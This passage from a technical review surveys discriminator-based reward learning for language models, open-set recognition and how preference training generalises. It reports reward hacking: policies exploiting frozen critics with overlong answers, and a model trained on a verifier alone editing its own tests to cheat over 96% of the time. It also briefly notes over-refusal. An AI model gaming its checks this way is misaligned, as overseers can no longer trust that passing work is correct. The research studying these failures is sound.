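| Wrong, with bullet points | 1.15 | −1.10 |
| Correct, without bullet points | −2.64 | 0.25 |
| Wrong, without bullet points | −3.99 | −1.10 |

Initially, bullet points add 5.1 to the score and correctness adds only 1.35, so a wrong answer with bullet points scores far above a correct one without them. A policy trained on this reward learns the format first. If the developer then refits the discriminator, format no longer distinguishes the demonstrations from the policy's outputs, and only correctness affects the score. The shortcut is temporary in this idealised case, but it persists if the discriminator stays frozen, if the policy can't reproduce the expert's style, or if a flexible discriminator keeps detecting subtler differences between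 the expert's writing and the policy's.

### Distillation with labels for the source alone

Chi and colleagues label every answer by its source. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), begins with a warm-up pass over answers from the teacher, GPT-5-Chat. During this pass, the student learns to imitate the teacher and the discriminator learns to tell their answers apart. Two adversarial passes follow. The table shows the scores GPT-4o gave to answers on 500 held-out chat prompts, where the teacher scored 51.7.

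| Student | Before training | Imitation only | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

GAD scores 0.5 to 1.6 points higher than imitation for every student. In almost all comparisons, human annotators also preferred GAD's answer on more than half of the prompts and the other answer on fewer than 30%. Authorship labels can evidently improve a model when the other author is better than the model.

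It is harder to tell how much of the improvement is quality and how much is style. The largest student scored 0.4 points higher than the teacher, although it was rewarded for resembling the teacher. Part of that lead may be luck, since Chi and colleagues picked the checkpoint with the highest GPT-4o score among those with answers of acceptable length. They also found that the imitation-only student shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the GAD student did, yet scored lower, so GAD teaches more than the teacher's phrases. They attribute this to GAD capturing the teacher's global style, which is still a matter of authorship.

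GAD works only if neither the student nor the discriminator gets too far ahead of the other. Skipping the discriminator's warm-up lowered the 7B student's score from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below imitation alone, and skipping the student's warm-up lowered it to 49.7. A frozen discriminator did much worse. Chi and colleagues trained one on the warmed-up student's answers, then kept it fixed while the student learned from its scores. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting it with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, quite unlike the teacher's. They saw no such exploitation when the discriminator kept learning.

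Lee, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for Vision-Language Models*, apply the same idea to models that answer questions about images. The discriminator is given the response but not the question or the image, so it could hardly check an answer. They don't expect it to learn quality, so they add a second reward from a judge model that compares each response with a known correct answer.

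On MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, Lee and colleagues' 7B Qwen student rose from 67.8 to 69.5 with the correctness reward alone and to 74.5 with both rewards. With two teachers, it scored 75.3 with a frozen discriminator and 79.7 with an updated one. The style reward can't be credited with the whole gain over the correctness reward alone, because the combined method also trains the student on the teachers' own responses. The method also depends on the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Without that penalty, the score dropped to 59.9, compared with 67.8 for the untrained model.

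### Counting agreeing answers as positive

If a critic learns style from source labels, one remedy is to stop labelling by source. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) does this for questions with a definite final answer. Its method, R-AIRL, builds the critic's training data in three steps.

1. The policy writes several chains of reasoning for each question.
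2. A chain whose final answer matches the expert's joins the expert's own reasoning as a positive example. All other chains are negatives.
3. Corrupted copies of the expert's reasoning join the negatives. For arithmetic, a program flips signs, changes numbers or swaps the final answer with an earlier figure. For medical and scientific questions, a ChatGPT model writes plausible reasoning that leads to a wrong answer.

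Both classes now contain text by both authors, so the critic can no longer infer the label from authorship alone. It can score a chain at its last token, at every fifteenth token or at every token, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy on those scores. Scoring only the last token was the most stable. Qwen2.5-7B got 38.4% on the GSM8K arithmetic problems when every token was scored, compared with 85.8% when only the last token was.

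The table gives the percentage of correct answers with last-token scores. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, and MedReason consists of medical exam questions. The checker rows come from ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward depends on whether the answer was right.

| Task | Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Supervised fine-tuning | 70.1 | 66.6 | 76.6 |
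| GSM8K | R-AIRL | 85.8 | 80.6 | 90.4 |
| GSM8K | Answer checker | 89.0 | 83.3 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Supervised fine-tuning | 48.1 | 47.2 | 53.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | R-AIRL | 48.5 | 43.3 | 55.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answer checker | 53.5 | 48.4 | 57.1 |
| MedReason | Supervised fine-tuning | 65.4 | 79.5 | 67.4 |
| MedReason | R-AIRL | 67.1 | 77.6 | 68.9 |
| MedReason | Answer checker | 69.2 | 82.8 | 71.8 |

R-AIRL beats supervised fine-tuning in seven of the nine cases, but by a wide margin only on arithmetic. The checker beats R-AIRL in all nine. That matters because Fanconi and colleagues describe R-AIRL as free of a verifier, yet a verifier on these tasks does compare a final answer with the expert's. A developer who can make that comparison could use it as the reward and skip the critic. The critic is more useful after training, since it can score answers to questions with no supplied solution.

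An ablation with Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K tests all-negative labelling almost directly. Without the agreement rule, only the expert's reasoning counts as positive. The table compares that critic with versions that add the rule and one kind of corruption. The ranking figure is the percentage chance that the critic scores a correct chain above an incorrect one, so guessing would give 50.

| Critic's training data | Policy's accuracy | Ranking of correct over incorrect |
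|---|---|---|
| All model outputs negative | 31 | 62 |
| Agreeing outputs positive | 56 | 77 |
| ... plus changed numbers | 58 | 78 |
| ... plus swapped numbers | 56 | 84 |
| ... plus flipped signs | 56 | 85 |

Relabelling the agreeing answers raised accuracy by 25 points and the correlation between reward and correctness from 0.18 to 0.47. With all the corruptions, that correlation reached 0.54, and the correlation between reward and formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11. This is the clearest evidence in text that a critic trained on source labels learns style and that better labels largely correct this, but it comes from one small model on one task. The corruptions improved the critic's ranking but hardly changed the policy.

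Some labels are still wrong. Faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer counts as positive, and with ten options a blind guess matches the expert 10% of the time. If the expert made a mistake, a correct answer counts as negative. An email or a poem has no final answer to match, and Fanconi and colleagues tested no open-ended tasks.

They also warn against judging such training by the discriminator. Its accuracy should fall toward 50% as the policy improves, but in some runs it fell, or the learned reward rose, without any lasting gain in correct answers. A policy that had learned only the expert's style would produce the same changes.

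### Letting the critic declare a tie

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) keep the source labels but no longer force the critic to choose. Their method, RARO, uses one language model as both policy and critic. The critic sees a question with two answers, one from the expert and one from the policy, reasons in writing, and then either picks the expert's answer or declares a tie. On the mathematical tasks the rewards are

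| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

A critic that can spot the expert's answer with probability $p$ earns $p$ on average by choosing and 0.55 by declaring a tie, so it does best to declare a tie whenever $p$ is below 0.55. Whether it declares a tie therefore depends on whether it can recognise the author, and two equally good answers in recognisably different styles don't count as a tie.

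For poems, Cai and colleagues set the critic's reward for declaring a tie to 0.5, which is what it would earn on average by guessing. The critic therefore gains nothing by declaring a tie, even though poems are where style is hardest to separate from quality.

The tests cover Countdown (combining four numbers to make 24), the DeepMath collection of mathematics problems, and writing poems from a prompt. GPT-5 compared each poem with the original human one. In the table, Countdown uses a model with 1.5 billion parameters and the other tasks use one with 7 billion.

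| Method | Countdown, % correct | DeepMath, % correct | Poems preferred to the human's, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 2.0 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7 | 42.3 | 5.9 |
| DPO with the expert always preferred | 40.4 | 36.9 | 5.1 |
| RARO | 54.4 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with a checker | 57.7 | 66.2 | – |

The DPO row shows the simplest form of all-negative labelling, with one sample per question in each of three rounds. The table lists the best round. On Countdown, accuracy fell from 40.4% to 32.5% and then 32.2% in later rounds, and on DeepMath it fell from 36.9% to 32.8% by the third round. These results are consistent with SPIN's late decline, but they are weak evidence about ties because the DPO runs started from the fine-tuned model, which had learned to answer without reasoning first, whereas RARO trained the model to reason.

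The ablations are a fairer comparison because they change one part of RARO at a time. On DeepMath with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 41.3% to

- 38.6% without the tie option, and
- 36.9% with a critic that labels each answer separately as the expert's or the policy's.

The separate labels are the closest to an ordinary discriminator, and they lower the score by 4.4 points. The tie option alone makes a difference of 2.7 points, but each figure has a standard deviation of 1.9, so that difference could well be due to chance.

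RARO needs no checkable answer, and its results on mathematics are impressive for a method that relies on source labels. The form of the data helps, because Cai and colleagues discard the worked solutions in DeepMath and the critic compares only final answers such as "y = x", which leave little room for style. However, the critic eventually declared a tie in about 70% of comparisons, while the policy answered only about 41% of test problems correctly. Many of those ties probably involved a wrong answer, which still earned the policy a reward of 0.6.

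On poems, which have many stylistic features, the rewards of both the policy and the critic oscillated during training. Even on mathematics, RARO needed a store of old answers to keep training stable. Without it, the policy cycled through tricks that the critic no longer detected, and accuracy fell to 35.4%, about the same as with supervised fine-tuning.

### Training the critic only on correct outputs

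*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) introduces VARL, a method that uses a verifier, such as a set of unit tests, instead of the critic to check whether an output is correct. The critic is a discriminator that estimates the probability $D$ that the output is human work. A correct output gets a reward of $D$, and an incorrect one gets zero. Only outputs that pass the verifier go into the discriminator's training data.

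Oracle filtering in the grid worlds removed successes from the negatives. VARL instead removes failures, so every negative is an output that the verifier accepted. If the discriminator's labels were meant to judge quality, all of its labels on model outputs would be wrong. They do little harm because the discriminator is now meant to recognise human style, and a correct answer in an unusual style still gets a higher reward than a wrong one.

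If the discriminator is ideal, the expected reward for a prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \alpha\left(\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\Delta}{4}\right), \qquad \Delta = \sum_z \frac{(\rho(z) - \pi(z))^2}{\rho(z) + \pi(z)},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of outputs that pass, and $\rho(z)$ and $\pi(z)$ are the frequencies of a feature $z$ among demonstrations and passing outputs. The distance $\Delta$ runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2 for no overlap. Damani and colleagues say the product makes resemblance secondary to correctness, which is true of a single output but not of the average. A policy that passes 65% of the time with a perfect match earns 0.325, while one that passes 90% of the time with $\Delta = 0.6$ earns 0.315.

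That trade-off did not hurt much. On a set of faulty Python programs, VARL raised the repair rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 50% to 65%, roughly matching reinforcement learning with the verifier alone. The verifier-only model tended to rewrite whole programs despite instructions not to, whereas VARL's changes were about as small as the human ones.

In a puzzle task where the model could cheat by editing its own tests, training with VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, and the model cheated about 1% of the time. With verifier-only training, it cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. One in ten demonstrations contained cheating, so a critic that recognises authorship can still work with some bad demonstrations as long as they are rare.

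The story experiments also measured diversity. Llama-3.1-8B wrote stories for Reddit prompts, and the "verifier" was a judge model that compared each one with a human story. According to a different judge, VARL's win rate against the human stories rose from 2% to 22%, and the verifier-only model did slightly better. Damani and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 classify 200 stories from each method by 15 traits such as genre, tone and pacing. The verifier-only stories were the least varied of any method and the furthest from the human ones. More than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. The distribution of traits in VARL's stories was much closer to that of the human stories.

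The source labels probably produced this benefit. If half of the model's stories are ominous, an ominous tone becomes evidence of machine authorship, so the reward for it falls. A stronger penalty for diverging from the fine-tuned model preserved less of the human variety and lowered the win rate more.

Damani and colleagues did not test the filter on its own. Their closest run to all-negative labelling trains the discriminator on unfiltered outputs and uses its score as the only reward. The resulting model made small edits but did not repair more programs, and its stories won only slightly more often. Because the run also drops the verifier's reward, it can't show how much the filter contributes. VARL also needs a verifier in addition to demonstrations, because nothing else rewards correctness.

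### Comparing only chosen features

Developers can also hide the evidence of authorship. For stories, VARL's discriminator received a Gemini model's short description of the plot, style and tone instead of the story. When Damani and colleagues gave it the full text, it relied heavily on length. The policy's stories then fluctuated widely in length during training, and the judge's reward was lower.

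*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* goes further with PARED, which reduces every response to eight numbers. One is its length, two are a judge model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the rest describe its topics. A logistic classifier uses these numbers, their squares and their products to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's samples. The reward for a response is the logarithm of the classifier's probability that it is a demonstration. Every sample still counts as a negative, but any two responses with the same eight numbers receive the same reward.

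The main experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the policy and 4,000 demonstrations from GPT-5.1, half written for adults and half for children. The table gives the share of decided comparisons that each method won against the original model, as judged by another Gemini model.

| Training | Starting from the original model | Starting after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0 | – |
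| DPO with all samples rejected | 46.9 | 82.0 |
| Average of the two judge scores as the reward | 72.4 | 73.8 |
| PARED | 72.1 | 85.8 |
| PARED without the length feature | 84.6 | 84.6 |

DPO with every model sample treated as the rejected response is the nearest equivalent of all-negative labelling on full text. PARED beats it by 25 points when training starts from the original model. After supervised fine-tuning, the lead is under four points and the confidence intervals overlap, though DPO still does slightly better than fine-tuning alone. The two methods differ in algorithm as well as input, and PARED also uses a judge's assessment, which DPO lacks.

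The judge's opinion may account for much of the result. When training started from the original model, rewarding the judge's two scores directly worked as well as PARED. The discriminator's contribution depends on the model. After fine-tuning, PARED was clearly better with Qwen, but with a small Gemma model the direct scores won 75.9% of comparisons and PARED won 61.8%.

The critic used so few features that the researchers could inspect the weight it gave each one. It gave positive weight to length for both audiences. When they froze it after fine-tuning, the average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The critic then scored the policy's response above the expert's in about 92% of pairs, and the policy's win rate fell to 58.1%. Refitting the critic during training kept responses near 648 tokens. Removing length from the features worked nearly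 as well, with the policy's win rate reaching 83.7% even with a frozen critic.

The demonstrations don't determine which features to use, so choosing them takes judgement. If length is a feature and the expert writes long answers, a good short answer loses reward. A good answer that approaches the question from a different angle also loses reward, because its mix of topics differs from the expert's. A factual error lowers the reward only if the judge's scores happen to reflect it.

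### Ranking answers by the same author

A critic that can only distinguish authors should be of little use for choosing among several answers by the same model. All three methods that work without a separate verifier have been tested on a version of this task, with the critic picking the best of 16 answers.

PARED's critics did worst. They ranked GPT-5.1's response above one from another model, GPT-OSS-20B, in 83% of pairs for adults and 91% for children. But when they chose among 16 responses from GPT-OSS-20B, their choice beat a random alternative in only 54.1% of decided comparisons for adults, which is consistent with chance, and 62.7% for children. The 16 responses were often similar, which left less to gain from choosing.

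In R-AIRL, the critic's choice beat a random one in 26 of 27 combinations of model, task and scoring scheme. In the arithmetic ablation, a critic trained with all outputs as negatives improved accuracy by 4 points over a random choice. Counting agreeing answers as positives raised the gain to 8 points, and adding flipped signs as well raised it to 18.

RARO's critic was trained on source labels. When it picked among the 7-billion-parameter model's answers in a knockout tournament, the model's accuracy on DeepMath rose from 57.8% to 68.4%. So a critic can learn something about quality from source labels, at least when it reasons before judging and is given little besides the answer. The same tournament helped much less on poems, where the whole text can reveal who wrote it. The 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against the human poems stayed at 25.0%, and GPT-5's separate rating of its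 poems rose only from 77.3 to 79.2 out of 100. The 3-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 17.2% to 21.9%, a difference that could be chance.

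## What does the training do on prompts it never covered?

A developer may collect demonstrations for a few thousand prompts, but users will ask the finished model about almost anything. For most of their questions, the training pairs contain neither a good answer nor a bad one. A simpler version of this problem occurs when an image classifier is given an object from a class absent from its training data. Researchers have studied that version, called open-set classification, for over a decade.

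### Boundaries that extend too far

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, give the example of a classifier that separates dogs from frogs and birds. A common method, the linear support vector machine, draws the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups. Everything on one side of it then counts as a dog, including a raccoon that resembles no dog in the training images. Scheirer and colleagues call the region far from all known data open space. Let $f(x) = 1$ where the classifier recognises the class and 0 elsewhere. They define the open-space risk as

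$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_O} f(x)\,dx},$$

where $S_O$ is a large ball around the training examples and $O$ is the open space inside it. The risk is the share of the recognised region that lies in open space. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020), a review, describes a later version in which open space is whatever remains of the ball after removing a small ball around each training sample.

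A one-dimensional example shows how large this share can be. A positive sample is at 1 and a negative one at −1, everything within a distance of 1 from either counts as known, and the large ball runs from −10 to 10. The widest-gap boundary is at 0, so the classifier recognises everything from 0 to 10. The stretch from 2 to 10 is open space, so the risk is 0.8. If the ball runs from −100 to 100, the risk is 0.98. Adding a second boundary at 3 lowers the risk to one third in both cases. Both samples keep the same labels, so training error can't favour one classifier over the other. Scheirer and colleagues' method adds a second boundary and minimises a weighted sum of training error and open-space risk.

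A network can also be highly confident on inputs far from its training data, so its confidence is not a reliable warning. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many regions and is linear within each. If we multiply an input by an ever larger number $\alpha$, it eventually stays in one region, where the class scores grow in proportion to $\alpha$. Suppose two classes have scores of $0.5\alpha$ and $0.2\alpha$. The network's confidence in the leading class is then 57% at $\alpha = 1$, 95% at 10 and 99.99% at 30. Hein and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition on the network, confidence approaches 100% as inputs are scaled up in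 almost every direction.

The theorem needs unbounded inputs, so, as the paper notes, it doesn't directly apply to images. It applies even less to language models, because their prompts consist of tokens from a finite vocabulary and their attention layers aren't piecewise linear. The theorem is a reason not to treat a confident score on an unfamiliar prompt as evidence, but it doesn't predict what a language model will do on such a prompt.

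### Training on examples of the unknown

One remedy is to let the classifier label an input as belonging to none of its known classes. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) introduced OpenMax, which does this for a network that is already trained. For each class, OpenMax averages the network's final scores over the training images that the network classified correctly, and fits a statistical distribution to the largest distances from that average. For a new image, it uses the image's distance from each average and the fitted distributions to estimate how likely the image is to be an outlier for each of the ten highest-scoring classes. It then moves part of each class's score to an extra class called "unknown".

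On 80,000 test images, 30,000 of which were from unseen categories or designed to fool the network, OpenMax classified 3,450 more correctly than a threshold on ordinary confidence did. OpenMax is unlikely to reject unknown classes that closely resemble a known one, such as an unfamiliar kind of shark. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) addresses the ReLU problem by proving that a suitably designed extra class stops confidence from approaching 100%.

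Another remedy is to train on some negatives and hope they represent the rest. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) compares several ways to do this. The simplest puts all negatives into one background class. The paper's Entropic Open-Set loss instead trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the known classes on negatives, and its Objectosphere loss also shrinks the network's internal response to them. The table shows the percentage of known images that each network classified correctly when the threshold let through 1% of the unknown ones. The digit networks trained on handwritten Latin letters as negatives, and the object networks trained on half the classes in another photo collection.

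| Training | Digits, with Devanagari characters as unknowns | Objects, with house numbers as unknowns | Objects, with the other half of the classes as unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negatives | 7.8 | 46.0 | 23.4 |
| Background class | 75.3 | 48.0 | 34.3 |
| Entropic Open-Set | 95.8 | 42.8 | 35.0 |
| Objectosphere | 96.6 | 50.7 | 36.0 |

The negatives helped a lot when the unknowns were characters from another script, but much less when the unknowns were house numbers and the negatives were photographs of objects. Dhamija and colleagues also found that using letters as negatives protected a digit network against photographs, but using photographs didn't protect it against letters. So negatives close to the known classes helped more than distant ones.

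Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, found that the variety of training outliers matters too. They trained classifiers on a large pool of outliers and tested them on kinds not in the pool. For a classifier of newsgroup posts, the training cut the share of ordinary posts wrongly flagged from 42.4% to 4.9%, at a threshold that caught 90% of the unfamiliar texts. In an image experiment, going from 10 to 30 outlier classes improved detection, but further classes added almost nothing.

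Outliers generated by another network worked worse than real ones. At a threshold that caught 95% of unfamiliar images, the false alarm rate rose from 32.3% to 37.3% with generated outliers, then fell to 11.8% after further training on real ones. When the outliers were noisy copies of the training images, the network memorised the noise pattern and failed to detect new kinds of outliers.

One experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues resembles preference training. An image model trained on pictures of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers. The researchers then trained it to rank the original pictures above varied images from the web. The chance that the model gave a random house number a lower probability than a random original picture rose from 16% to 76%, even though the web images came from a different collection than the house numbers. Training a model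 to rank real data above negatives can therefore generalise to negatives of another kind. However, their loss stops rewarding a larger gap between the two once the gap reaches a fixed size, whereas the DPO loss continues to reward it.

A classifier may not always need special training to detect unknown classes. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found a correlation of 0.95 between a classifier's accuracy on known classes and its ability to detect unknown ones on the standard small benchmarks. On ImageNet, across different network designs, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Longer training and better image augmentation improved both abilities. These were general improvements, so the correlation doesn't imply that fitting a model more closely to a narrow set of demonstrations will help it on new prompts.

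### What carries over to the labelling rule

A model's samples on a demonstrated prompt serve as known negatives, and they resemble the demonstration the way letters resemble digits. They cover only what the model is likely to write, so they won't include answers it almost never produces.

The model's samples are worse negatives in two other ways. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the known images from their pool of outliers before training, but all-negative labelling counts every good answer as a negative. The samples also come from one model on one set of prompts, so they are probably more like the generated outliers than like the varied web images.

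The training has no pairs for a prompt without a demonstration. The survey *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) defines open space as whatever is far from both the known classes and the known negatives, and most prompts that users write are in this position. A developer could apply the classifiers' remedies to a separate discriminator, for example by having it return a neutral score when a prompt is unlike anything in its training data.

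The policy's probabilities over responses must sum to one for every prompt, so it has to assign probability to some responses even on prompts the training never covered. A digit classifier can sensibly express ignorance by giving all ten digits equal probability, but a language model that gave all tokens equal probability would write gibberish. Like any other response, "I don't know" becomes more likely only if the demonstrations or the shared parameters favour it. Answering as the reference model would is a more natural default for unfamiliar prompts, but the DPO loss doesn't enforce it because it has no term for prompts outside the dataset.

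### How a comparison reaches another prompt

The contrast can affect a new prompt only through parameters that the prompts share. The simplest case is a model in which training changes just the last layer. This layer holds a vector $u_k$ for each one-token answer $k$, and the answer's score is $u_k \cdot h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the model's internal vector for the prompt. A training step that ranks A above B on prompt $x$ adds a multiple of $h(x)$ to $u_A$ and subtracts the same multiple from $u_B$. On another prompt $x'$, the scores then change by

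$$\Delta z_A = \eta\, h(x)\cdot h(x'), \qquad \Delta z_B = -\eta\, h(x)\cdot h(x'),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step, and all other scores stay the same. If the two internal vectors point the same way, the preference for A carries over. If they are at right angles, nothing happens, and if they point in opposite directions, the preference reverses.

Even a preference that carries over to a new prompt can have an unexpected result. Suppose answer A hardly suits the new prompt, while B is what the model usually writes there. The table shows the new prompt's probabilities after a supervised step and after a contrast step on the demonstrated prompt. The contrast step changes the scores of A and B by one unit. For the supervised step, the model's probabilities on the demonstrated prompt are those from the original four-answer example.

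| Answer | Before | After ranking A above B | After a supervised step on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | 0.043 | 0.027 |
| B | 0.600 | 0.346 | 0.542 |
| C | 0.300 | 0.470 | 0.315 |
| D | 0.090 | 0.141 | 0.115 |

The comparison involved only A and B, but C gains the most and is now the most likely answer. Whether this matters depends on how well C answers the new prompt, and the training data contain no information about that. The supervised step has the same side effect, but much smaller.

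This difference applies to a single pair. If we average the contrast step over A, B, C and D, weighted by how often the model samples each, the scores change exactly as they do in the supervised step. The argument that SPIN's first step in each round is, on average, a supervised step applies to the gradient of every parameter, so it also holds for prompts without demonstrations. Any systematic effect of the negatives on new prompts must therefore build up later in the round, once the samples no longer match the current model.

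### How well implicit rewards rank unfamiliar responses

A model trained with DPO can also score any response through its implicit reward, and these scores can be used to test whether a learned preference holds beyond the training data. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the implicit reward with an explicit reward model, which has the same kind of network but computes the score with an extra output. They trained both on the same preference pairs, using three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

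On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit reward in 52% of experiments, so the two were about equal. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90%. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most. They also found, in separate tests, that the implicit reward did worse when the prompts changed from Reddit posts to news articles and when the prompts stayed the same but a different model wrote the responses.

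The gap also affected later training. Lin and colleagues started with a DPO model that won 10.1% of comparisons with GPT-4 and trained it for two more rounds on new prompts, using a reward model to choose the better response. The win rate rose to 13.9% with an explicit reward model and to 11.1% with an implicit one.

A likely cause is that the implicit reward depends heavily on individual words. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained small models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement to four ways of disagreeing. When the statements were new but the responses kept their original wording, the implicit and explicit rewards both ranked every pair correctly. When the responses were paraphrased, the explicit reward still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit reward ranked only 2% correctly, far below chance.

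The equation above partly explains this. Training on a comparison between A and B doesn't change the gap between two other one-token answers on any prompt, and Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward trained this way can't rank unseen tokens better than chance. In longer responses it can do worse than chance, because raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of others that fit in the same place. Raising "agree", for example, lowers "concur", although they mean the same thing. An explicit reward instead uses the internal vector of the whole response, which is similar for both wordings.

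They then tested six models on realistic data. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | The same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics with different wording | 98.8 | 51.5 |
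| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit reward is clearly better in one row, where both rewards were trained on chat and tested on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason as an open question. When the rewards were trained on mathematics and code and tested on chat, both had accuracy close to chance, so the implicit reward doesn't have a general advantage on unfamiliar topics. Lin and colleagues' result for news articles doesn't contradict the advantage on mathematics and code, because a change from Reddit posts to news also changes the wording of the summaries.

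These studies used ordinary preference pairs, in which one response was better according to someone's judgement or a known answer. When all of the model's own outputs are labelled as worse, the model may carry over to new prompts a preference for text the demonstrator wrote rather than for better text. A separate text discriminator, as in Chi and colleagues' distillation method, has the form of an explicit reward, so it might recognise the teacher across many wordings without being any better at recognising quality.

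A model can also rank answers correctly without being able to write good ones. Razin and colleagues trained a model to distinguish valid round trips through a network of points from invalid ones. Its implicit reward was 99.3% accurate on new networks, but the model produced no valid trips.

### Supervised and on-policy training on new tasks

A larger literature compares what models write after different kinds of training. Its best-known claim is that supervised fine-tuning memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) supports this claim for legal translation, where reinforcement learning consistently beat supervised fine-tuning. The paper also cites a study of medical questions in which reinforcement learning was 8 points more accurate on unfamiliar data, and a translation study in which it did better on languages absent from training.

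*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) is more sceptical, pointing out that many of these studies used small or old models and that some trained on data of uneven quality. Many measured whether the model kept its existing abilities rather than whether it learned something that works on new tasks. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025), for instance, uses "out of distribution" for general abilities from pretraining that the fine-tuning didn't target. SPIN's losses on exam questions are also a failure to keep an ability, and are little evidence of whether the model could apply the demonstrator's skills to a new task.

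*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning generalises well to similar tasks and to much harder ones when the prompts are varied and the demonstrations include written-out reasoning. If this is right, the seven demonstrations in a DITTO run are a poor basis for learning anything broadly applicable, whatever labels the samples get.

*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traces the weakness to how supervised training weights tokens. Supervised training can be written as reinforcement learning with a reward of $1/p$ for reproducing a demonstrated token, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to that token. The reward is 2 for a token with probability 0.5 and 100 for one with probability 0.01, so a few unlikely tokens can dominate an update. Multiplying each token's loss by $p$ cancels this factor, and doing so improved results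 on several difficult benchmarks. *One-Token Rollout* (2025) instead attributes the weakness to the lack of on-policy data, and reports consistent gains in mathematics, coding and general reasoning from treating every token as a small on-policy trial.

The reweighting method contains no negatives, so a self-play method's win over ordinary fine-tuning on a new task doesn't show that its negatives caused the improvement. The successes of reinforcement learning also don't transfer directly to all-negative labelling, because reinforcement learning rewards usually depend on whether an answer is correct. All-negative labelling can also use on-policy samples, but its labels carry no information about their quality.

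None of these studies isolates the effect of all-negative labelling on unseen prompts. That would require an experiment that keeps the demonstrations, samples, loss and number of updates the same, changes only the labels on good outputs, and tests on prompts of another kind. The closest result on text comes from Cai and colleagues' DPO run, which always ranked the expert's answer first and reduced mathematical accuracy. But the experiment had no version with corrected labels, and the test problems were of the same kind as the training problems. The grid-world experiments did change only the labels, but their agents carried out the same few kinds of task in training and testing.

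### Useful transfer, borrowed style and drift

There is good evidence that the training helps on new prompts that resemble the old ones. Chi and colleagues' students beat imitation on held-out conversations, and the 16 people who tested DITTO preferred its emails on prompts they had written no demonstration for. The evidence is thin for prompts that differ more from the old ones. For example, SPIN's large gain in following explicit instructions appeared in only one of two reruns.

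Style should transfer more easily than substance because pushes towards a shared style add up across demonstrations. Suppose 1,000 pairs all push the model towards shorter sentences, while each also pushes it towards the content of its own demonstration. The pushes on sentence length add up to 1,000 times a single push. If the pushes on content point in unrelated directions, they add up to only about 32 times a single push, the square root of 1,000. This effect has little to do with false negatives, and supervised fine-tuning accumulates style in the same way. Ren and Sutherland found that supervised fine-tuning made demonstrations for some questions more likely as answers to other questions. Ranking demonstrations above the model's outputs may make its style more extreme than the demonstrator's, because a fixed set of samples keeps pushing after the model has matched the demonstrator.

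Copying the style of the demonstrations could explain why the Bilibili model refused too often and why DITTO's models sometimes said they had no idea how to write code, a plausible reply from the student whose emails they had learned to imitate. Neither study compared these results with supervised training on the same demonstrations, so ranking the models' own outputs lower may not have caused either behavior.

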